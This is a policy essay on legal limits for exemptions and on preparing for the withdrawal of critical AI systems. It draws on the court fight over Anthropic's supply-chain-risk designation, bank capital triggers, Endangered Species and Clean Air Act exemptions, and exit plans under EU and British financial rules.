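Anthropic went to a federal trial court in San Francisco to challenge its designation under a law covering suppliers to sensitive military systems. It argued that the Pentagon was punishing it for its public views, in violation of the First Amendment. The government replied that the real issue was whether commanders could rely on a supplier that objected to some military uses. Anthropic denied that it could switch off or alter a model already running on the Pentagon's classified systems.

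On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked both Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk and President Trump's instruction that all federal agencies stop using the company's products. She called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In August, a federal court in California found the designation unconstitutional, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

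The other law, passed in 2018, lets agencies exclude risky technology suppliers from federal contracts more generally. Challenges under it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges thought interfering with how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war would be worse than financial harm to one company.

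On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, and the full court does not appear to have announced a decision on the request.

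### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the two laws is part of the explanation. The law at issue in California covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, and it is hard to call an American company an adversary for arguing openly about the terms of a contract. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" will do so, so it is much easier to apply to a domestic supplier with no foreign ties.

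The courts also had different jobs. The appeals court decides whether the record that officials compiled, which can include classified evidence the company never sees, substantially supports their decision. The trial court had to look closely at the officials' motive. A decision can have some factual support and still be a punishment. For example, a city might close a restaurant that has a dirty kitchen, but only because its owner criticised the mayor.

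These differences do not fully explain why the two courts ruled differently. The 2018 law also requires the appeals court to strike down a designation that violates the Constitution, so that court could have ruled for Anthropic on the same ground as the California court. The judges in the majority evidently either saw the motive differently or trusted the Pentagon more than the California court did.

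Anthropic's victory in California had only partial effect, because the Washington ruling left the other designation in force. The majority's reasoning could also apply to almost any other developer, since developers can influence the models they train and update. A developer would need that influence to repair a model that turned out to be dangerous. If the government treats it as a threat, developers that want military contracts have a reason to give it up.

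### What judges check and what they leave to officials

Judges are most willing to overrule officials on questions of legal interpretation. Brown could decide whether a turbine on a trailer is a "mobile source" without understanding Grok. Judges can also check whether officials followed the required steps, such as carrying out an environmental assessment or giving a company notice. Retaliation is harder to prove, but courts have long experience judging motives from letters, speeches and the order of events.

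Courts are much more cautious when military need is at stake. A judge who stops a weapon or a training exercise may not know what the enemy is planning, and could share the blame for a defeat. Judges also tend to defer on technical risk. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's influence over its models was dangerous, although no public test or incident had shown the company tampering with a model.

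This division affects how each side argues. An official who wants to protect a critical system usually does better with a sworn statement about military need than with a debatable reading of the law. An opponent does better by showing that the official had no legal power to act. Neither strategy gives anyone a reason to find out how dangerous the system is. A judge could uphold an order against a safe model because the official had the authority to issue it, or strike down an order against a dangerous one because the official used the wrong law.

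A judge can be deferential and still question a general claim. Brown could ask the Pentagon how many megawatts the military version of Grok uses, and hear the answer in private if it is secret. Federal rules also let judges appoint independent experts, though they rarely do. Such an expert could check the Pentagon's figure against xAI's records.

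## Rules that limit exemptions and plans that make withdrawal affordable

A judge can review an exemption only after somebody sues, and a dangerous system may run for months before the judge rules. Legislators can set limits earlier by specifying in law who may grant an exemption, on what grounds and for how long. Governments and companies can also prepare for withdrawals so that fewer systems need an exemption.

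### Seven limits on an exemption

| Limit | What it does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision-maker | Makes one person answerable | The person wants the system to keep running, or claims the law left no choice |
| Written reasons | Give courts and later officials something to check | Officials repeat the wording of the law without evidence |
| Compensating measures | Reduce the danger while the system runs | Nobody checks them, or the company gets them removed |
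| Sunset clause | Forces a new decision on a set date | Officials renew the exemption by habit, or repeal the rule before the date arrives |
| Disclosure to legislators | Lets them object, change the law or cut funding | The notice arrives after the decision, and legislators do nothing |
| Independent investigation | Supplies facts from people with no stake in the answer | It comes too late, or officials ignore it |
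| Automatic trigger | Takes away the option of waiting | The trigger measures the wrong thing, or measures it too late |

US laws on banks, endangered species and air pollution combine these limits in different ways.

### Banks and the 90-day deadline

In the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring regulators to act when a bank's capital falls too low. The purpose, according to the U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action*, is to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the deposit insurance fund.

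Capital absorbs a bank's losses. A bank with $100 of assets and $8 of capital can lose $8 before it owes more than it owns. For most of the thresholds, regulators weight assets by risk, so an ordinary business loan counts for more than a government bond.

| Category | Main threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | Capital of at least 10% of risk-weighted assets | No special restrictions |
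| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | A recovery plan, normally within 45 days, and limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Stronger measures, such as a forced sale of shares or new managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity, the most solid form of capital, of 2% of total assets or less | Closure within 90 days, unless regulators justify another course |

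A regulator normally closes a bank by appointing a receiver, who sells it or pays its insured depositors. To do something else, the regulator needs the agreement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, and must document why the alternative is better. The decision lapses after 90 days unless the regulator renews it.

The last test comes in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after the bank became critically undercapitalised. If its capital is still too low, a receiver must take over unless the heads of both agencies certify that the bank is viable. To qualify for this exception, the bank must also have a positive net worth, be following its recovery plan, be profitable or have rising earnings, and be reducing its share of bad loans.

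The FDIC's veto is probably the best part of this design, because the agency's own fund pays if a delay goes wrong. By contrast, a military unit that wants to keep using a faulty AI system may not bear the consequences of an accident.

The results were still disappointing. More than 300 banks failed between 2007 and 2011, at an estimated cost to the fund of almost $60 billion. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that every bank that failed after going through the process caused a loss. These losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as those of failed banks that had never gone through the process, according to its *Bank Regulation* (2011).

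The comparison covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out those that raised money in time because they feared the thresholds. But it is strong evidence that the trigger came too late for the banks that did fail. A bank may report $2 of capital for every $100 of assets while its loans are worth $10 less than its accounts show, so its real capital is already gone when it reaches the 2% threshold.

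More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulators' watch list, for over a year on average, but in many cases regulators did nothing until the bank's last days. They could have acted earlier, but they were required to act only once a bank's capital fell below set thresholds.

The same weakness reappeared in 2023. GAO later noted that Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank both had strong capital measures the year before they failed. Supervisors had identified problems at both as early as 2018 without taking enforcement action. The two failures may cost the fund $22.5 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). GAO asked Congress to add triggers tied to unsafe practices, but had recorded no action by Congress as of February 2026.

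Officials also made an exception in 2023 to protect every depositor at the two banks, including those with balances above the usual $250,000 limit. This required approval from two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury secretary, who had to consult the president. They all agreed within a weekend. Requiring several officials to approve an exemption may not slow it much when they all fear the same crisis.

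### The Endangered Species Committee

Congress created the Endangered Species Committee in 1978, after the Supreme Court stopped the Tellico Dam to protect the snail darter. Its six federal members are the secretaries of the interior, agriculture and the army, and the heads of the Council of Economic Advisers, the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Representatives of the affected states share a seventh vote. An exemption needs at least five votes.

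An agency, a governor or a company must normally apply for an exemption first. The committee can grant one only if the project has no reasonable alternative, its benefits outweigh those of other options, and it matters to a region or the nation. The committee must also require measures to reduce the harm.

These limits had some effect. In 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam, but Congress then exempted it in a spending bill. The committee granted only two exemptions in its first 47 years, in 1979 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee ("God Squad") Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). After the 1992 exemption, for timber sales in Oregon, an appeals court ruled that White House staff could not lobby committee members privately.

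But another clause of the Act requires the committee to grant an exemption if the defence secretary finds it necessary for national security. Pete Hegseth made the first such finding on 13 March 2026, for oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. The committee met for about 15 minutes on 31 March and approved the exemption unanimously, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil, gas industry secures Endangered Species Act exemption in Gulf of Mexico*.

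Hegseth predicted that environmental lawsuits could halt Gulf oil production, disrupting military operations and helping Iran and Russia. In 2024 a court had struck down the scientific assessment that the drilling relied on, but it allowed time for a replacement, and production continued without interruption. Government scientists had estimated in 2022 that 51 Rice's whales remained, and the new assessment found that drilling could endanger the species' survival unless companies took precautions.

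The Endangered Species Committee (2026) concluded that a national security finding overrides the usual application and standards, and the duty to set new protective measures. The drilling programme's existing precautions stay in force. The exemption lasts as long as the activities do. It covers leases issued through 2029 that may run for 40 years, so it could last until about 2069.

One official's finding therefore overrode each limit in the Act. The committee could say that it had no choice, and Hegseth did not have to apply its standards. A similar clause in an AI law would let a defence secretary write a letter to protect a model from a withdrawal order.

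No court has yet decided whether the finding was justified. In June a federal judge in Maryland dismissed a challenge to the scientific assessment because the exemption had made it irrelevant, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision*. In November another federal court dismissed three suits against the exemption because only appeals courts may hear them. Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026) reports that environmental groups have withdrawn their appeals court petitions. The remaining case was brought by the oil and gas side and concerns whether the committee can attach any protective measures to an exemption. Judges will hear it on 6 January 2027.

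### Two-year exemptions from clean air rules

The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt an industrial site from limits on toxic air pollution for up to two years. The president must first determine that the technology to meet the limits "is not available" and that the exemption serves national security. The president can renew the exemption for up to two years at a time and must report each exemption and renewal to Congress.

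No president had used this power before 2025. That March, the EPA invited companies to apply by email for exemptions from nine Biden administration rules, according to its *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information*. By October 2026 President Trump had exempted 202 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico, including chemical plants, copper smelters and coal power stations. About 3.3 million people live within three miles of an exempted facility.

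The two conditions look strict, but the written reasons for the exemptions did little to show that the sites met them. Lipton and Joselow (2026), in *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass*, reviewed more than 10,000 pages of government documents and found that the necessary equipment was readily accessible and that the security claims were supported by little detail. The chemical industry's trade group replies that one of the rules set unrealistic timelines and that technology for some of its requirements does not exist. That could be true of some plants, but showing it would require evidence about each one. Grist's *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled* reports that Trump's orders gave no such evidence.

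The two-year limit failed in a different way. The administration exempted the Labadie coal plant in Missouri from a rule tightening mercury limits until July 2029, then repealed the rule before the tighter limits were due to start. The plant's owner told KBIA that the exemption had saved customers from spending that "ultimately proved unnecessary" (*Communities worry for their health after Trump weakens pollution limits*, 2026). The spending was unnecessary because the administration had repealed the rule. It has rescinded, revised or reopened all nine rules, so many of the other exemptions may never need renewing either.

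The duty to report exemptions to Congress has been used to argue against court review. Community groups sued over the chemical plant exemptions in October 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues that this duty suggests Congress, rather than the courts, should oversee the exemptions. The court does not appear to have ruled. Legislators who want oversight by both Congress and the courts should say so in the law.

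The *No Passes for Polluters Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from April 2026, would abolish this exemption. Several other exemptions in the Act would take effect only if two-thirds of each house approved them. That threshold would stop most abuses, but it could also block an exemption needed in a real emergency.

Courts can enforce a limit when the law defines an emergency narrowly enough. In May 2025 the Energy Department used short-term emergency powers to keep a Michigan coal plant open past its retirement date, and then repeatedly renewed the order. An appeals court ruled in September 2026 that the department had overstepped, calling the power "a narrow, last-resort backstop". The ruling did not immediately close the plant, which by then had cost $259 million to keep open, according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no 'emergency'*.

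### Separating safety from command after Nimrod

Britain's Nimrod reforms addressed a different weakness, which was that the people who judged an aircraft's safety also needed it to fly. Before a Nimrod exploded in 2006, its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case that left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% unclassified. The Ministry of Defence accepted it anyway. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years.

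The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. The authority writes the flight safety rules, approves the organisations that design and maintain aircraft, and audits the squadrons, but it does not run operations. Commanders still decide whether to fly. Certain named commanders, called duty holders, are personally accountable for the risk to life and must stop an activity if they cannot make that risk tolerable.

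Little public evidence shows how often the regulator, which belongs to the same ministry as the armed forces, has stopped commanders from using an aircraft they badly needed. A fall in accidents would prove little by itself, since Britain has also retired old aircraft and ended its combat role in Afghanistan.

For military AI, the equivalent would be a test office whose budget and promotions do not depend on the command that wants the system. It would need access to classified results, which an outside regulator may never get.

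### What could trigger action on an AI system

Most of these limits, such as requiring two signatures or an expiry date for an exemption, would carry over to AI with little change. An automatic trigger would be harder to adapt, because AI has no measure like a bank's capital ratio. Regulators can calculate that ratio for every bank from audited accounts, and it relates directly to the harm they want to prevent. A model's score on a safety test depends on which questions the testers chose, and two models with the same score may be dangerous in different ways. Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks, but it covers only one kind of failure.

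Chance also affects test results. Suppose a law allows one harmful answer in 1,000 and restricts any model that gives two or more in a test of 1,000 prompts. A model that fails twice as often as the law allows would still pass 41% of the time, while one that fails half as often as allowed would be restricted 9% of the time. If testers used 20,000 prompts and restricted any model with more than 20 failures, both error rates would fall below 1%. A test large enough to be this accurate is practical for common faults but not for a fault that appears once in a million uses.

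Ortega's proposal, described earlier, needs no common score because it counts any event that weakens a developer's own safety argument as an incident. A government agency would then coordinate emergency containment if necessary, investigate the cause, and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. This suits AI because each developer's argument can cover the dangers of its own model. But a developer that made only vague claims would rarely have an incident to report, so an independent reviewer would have to approve the argument first.

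Triggers based on conduct are easier to define, because a developer either does or does not meet a repair deadline, report an incident or admit inspectors. For example, a regulator could give the developer of a faulty hospital assistant 60 days to repair it. If the developer missed the deadline, the assistant would stop handling chest pain cases on day 61 unless two officials signed a public extension of at most 30 days. One of the officials would have to come from a body that does not use or sell the assistant.

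Such a trigger requires a decision but not a shutdown, which matters when withdrawing a system could kill people. It would also have avoided part of the banks' problem, because a missed deadline is visible long before the final harm. However, some US agencies kept high-impact AI running with incomplete safeguards after the April 2026 deadline, so a default works only if outsiders can see whether officials followed it. Exemptions could also follow the derogation in Article 46 of the AI Act, which lets a safety check happen later without lowering the standard.

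### Substitutes, stages and shutdown exercises

Rules like these are easier to enforce when a withdrawal does less damage. In the earlier worked example, a ready substitute cut the monthly disruption cost from $600 million to $50 million. But a substitute is ready only if somebody has tested it on the user's work. A hospital that names a rival model as its backup in a contract without testing it may discover, when the withdrawal happens, that the model cannot read its patient records.

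The substitute must also be free of the fault that caused the withdrawal. If two developers trained their models on similar medical data, both models may underestimate the risk of heart attacks in women. If 3,000 hospitals all choose the same substitute, its developer may also lack the computing power to take them on in one day. Individual hospitals cannot see this problem, so a regulator would have to collect their plans and add up the demand.

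An older version of the same model is often the quickest replacement because it needs few changes to a customer's software. Anthropic's customers switched to older versions in June 2026. Regulators could require developers to keep the last version that passed its tests available for a year, though that version may have its own faults.

A withdrawal can also happen in stages. The regulator could first stop new hospitals from adopting the hospital assistant and bar it from chest pain cases. Hospitals with a tested substitute could switch next, and those without one could keep the assistant longer under a nurse's supervision. If chest pain cases are a tenth of the work but carry most of the danger, the first stage removes most of the risk while hospitals already using the assistant keep it for the other nine-tenths. The Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 in stages, starting with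 infrastructure defenders.

Switching a system off briefly is the most reliable way to learn how much disruption its withdrawal would cause. A hospital could run one quiet shift a month without the assistant, measure how long patients waited, and compare the nurses' decisions with the assistant's. To protect patients, the assistant could keep running in the background and alert a supervisor if it detected an emergency that the nurses had missed. Technology companies already run similar tests. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program randomly shuts down the company's servers during working hours so that engineers can find weak points before a real failure occurs.

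Exercises also maintain human skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found a growth in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they started using it. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. But if skills do fade, a hospital's manual backup gets worse every year it goes unused, and withdrawing the AI becomes more disruptive without anyone noticing.

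### Continuity plans and the lesson of banks' living wills

Large American banks must write resolution plans, often called living wills, that explain how they could go through bankruptcy without seriously damaging the financial system. The duty comes from the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. A developer of critical AI could write a similar plan for the withdrawal of its main model. It might contain:

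- a list of customers that use the model for essential work, with the time each could manage without it
- a substitute for each of those uses, and the results of the latest tests
- a way to move customers' data and instructions to another supplier
- the names of the people who can switch the model off and restore it
- the order in which different uses would stop

Regulators have to be able to reject a bad plan. In April 2016, US regulators rejected the plans of five large American banks. Wells Fargo had still not fixed its plan by December, so the regulators barred it from creating new foreign entities or buying non-bank subsidiaries. They lifted the restrictions four months later, after the bank submitted an acceptable version. The penalty worked quickly and took nothing away from existing customers. An AI regulator could likewise stop a developer without a credible plan from signing new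 contracts with hospitals or power companies.

Officials may not use a plan even when they have one. Swiss authorities had a plan for closing Credit Suisse in an orderly way, but when the bank neared collapse in March 2023, they instead arranged its sale to UBS with public support. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that using the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. An international review later judged that the plan could have worked. Officials may not trust a procedure that nobody has tried, which is another reason to practise. Practising is easier with AI than with banks, because a hospital can switch off a model for an evening, but nobody can make a bank fail as a test.

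Someone must also decide which developers need a plan. *Systemically Important Technology* proposes a council of regulators that would designate critical technology companies based on their size, their connections with other businesses and how easily customers could replace them. It would be modeled on the US council that monitors risks to the financial system. That council designated four nonbank companies for stricter supervision, but by late 2018 a court had struck down one designation and the council had withdrawn the other three. A new council would probably face similar lawsuits from technology companies.

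A small hospital may be unable to pay for a second supplier in case its AI system is withdrawn. There is a good argument for charging developers instead, since their customers' dependence brings them revenue and more lenient regulation. Developers would pass part of the cost on to customers, but the price of a critical system would then include the cost of preparing for its removal.

### What Europe and Britain require of suppliers to finance

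Financial regulation already contains many of these ideas. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to have a tested exit plan for any technology service that supports a critical or important function, and contracts that give them time to change suppliers. These duties apply even if regulators have not designated the supplier as critical, so a bank that relies on a specialist AI developer for an important function should already have a plan for losing that developer.

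An EU authority also supervises designated suppliers directly. It can inspect them and recommend changes, and they have 60 days to say whether they will comply. It can fine them up to 1% of their average daily worldwide turnover for each day they withhold information, for up to six months, but it cannot fine them just for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service.

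Britain's rules require designated suppliers to map the resources behind their critical services, test each year whether they could keep those services running through a severe disruption, and rehearse their response to incidents with a sample of customers. Suppliers must also plan for the end of a service, including how customers would recover their data. Regulators can direct a supplier to act and, if it breaks the rules, restrict or prohibit its services to financial firms.

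Neither the EU nor Britain has yet designated a specialist AI developer. Supervisors may be able to examine the models that banks rent through designated cloud providers, but the developers of those models could still escape direct supervision.

The rules also focus on whether a service is available and secure, so a model that runs without interruption but unfairly rejects loan applicants could pass every resilience test. For safety enforcement, the exit plans are therefore more useful than the supervision. They would work equally well whether a supplier went bankrupt or a regulator withdrew its model, provided the bank's backup did not have the same fault.

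### A proposed American agency for AI security reviews

The United States has no comparable preparation for a frontier model that many industries use. Rasser argues that the Fable 5 suspension showed that the country lacks an AI security review agency, and that Congress should create one. The agency would have adequate funding, safeguards against capture, and its own legal authority for emergency remedies. It would apply the same process to every developer whose model raised comparable national security questions. Allied countries could eventually recognise one another's reviews.

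An agency like this could have tried Amazon's jailbreak on tasks that only Mythos 5 could do, a test that was missing from the Fable 5 dispute. If the jailbreak had failed on those tasks, a narrow restriction might have been enough. The agency could also have used a power that Congress had designed for hosted models, instead of an export law that may not cover them.

Critics of a new agency usually object that industry would capture it or politicians would use it against their enemies. Rasser replies that the existing system is already open to both, because officials acted on one company's unvalidated claims about another's product. This is a fair criticism of the June process, but it does not prove that a new agency would do better. The EPA has had a statute, expert staff and formal procedures for half a century. Yet Lipton and Joselow report that a former industry lobbyist took charge of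 its air office and helped handle the exemption requests, and that industry executives effectively ran one meeting with its staff.

The EPA case also provides the best argument for an agency, which is that a formal process may not prevent capture but makes it easier to discover and challenge. The EPA's procedures left thousands of pages of emails and other documents, which let journalists and community groups check the government's reasons. Nobody outside the government can check the reasons for the Fable 5 order in this way.

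An agency's usefulness would depend on details that Congress would have to settle. An emergency order could lapse after 30 days unless the agency published a summary of its evidence, with classified parts going to congressional committees and a judge. The staff who test models could work separately from the officials who restrict the models, just as transport accident investigators work separately from regulators. Limits on staff moving between the agency and the companies it reviews would reduce conflicts of interest but would make it harder to hire people who understand frontier models.

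Funding may matter as much as legal independence. Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office by about half with a single order, even though Congress had created the office. A law setting up an AI agency could require a minimum number of testers and fund them with a fee on large developers. If a formula set the fee, neither the companies nor the White House could reduce it after an unwelcome finding.
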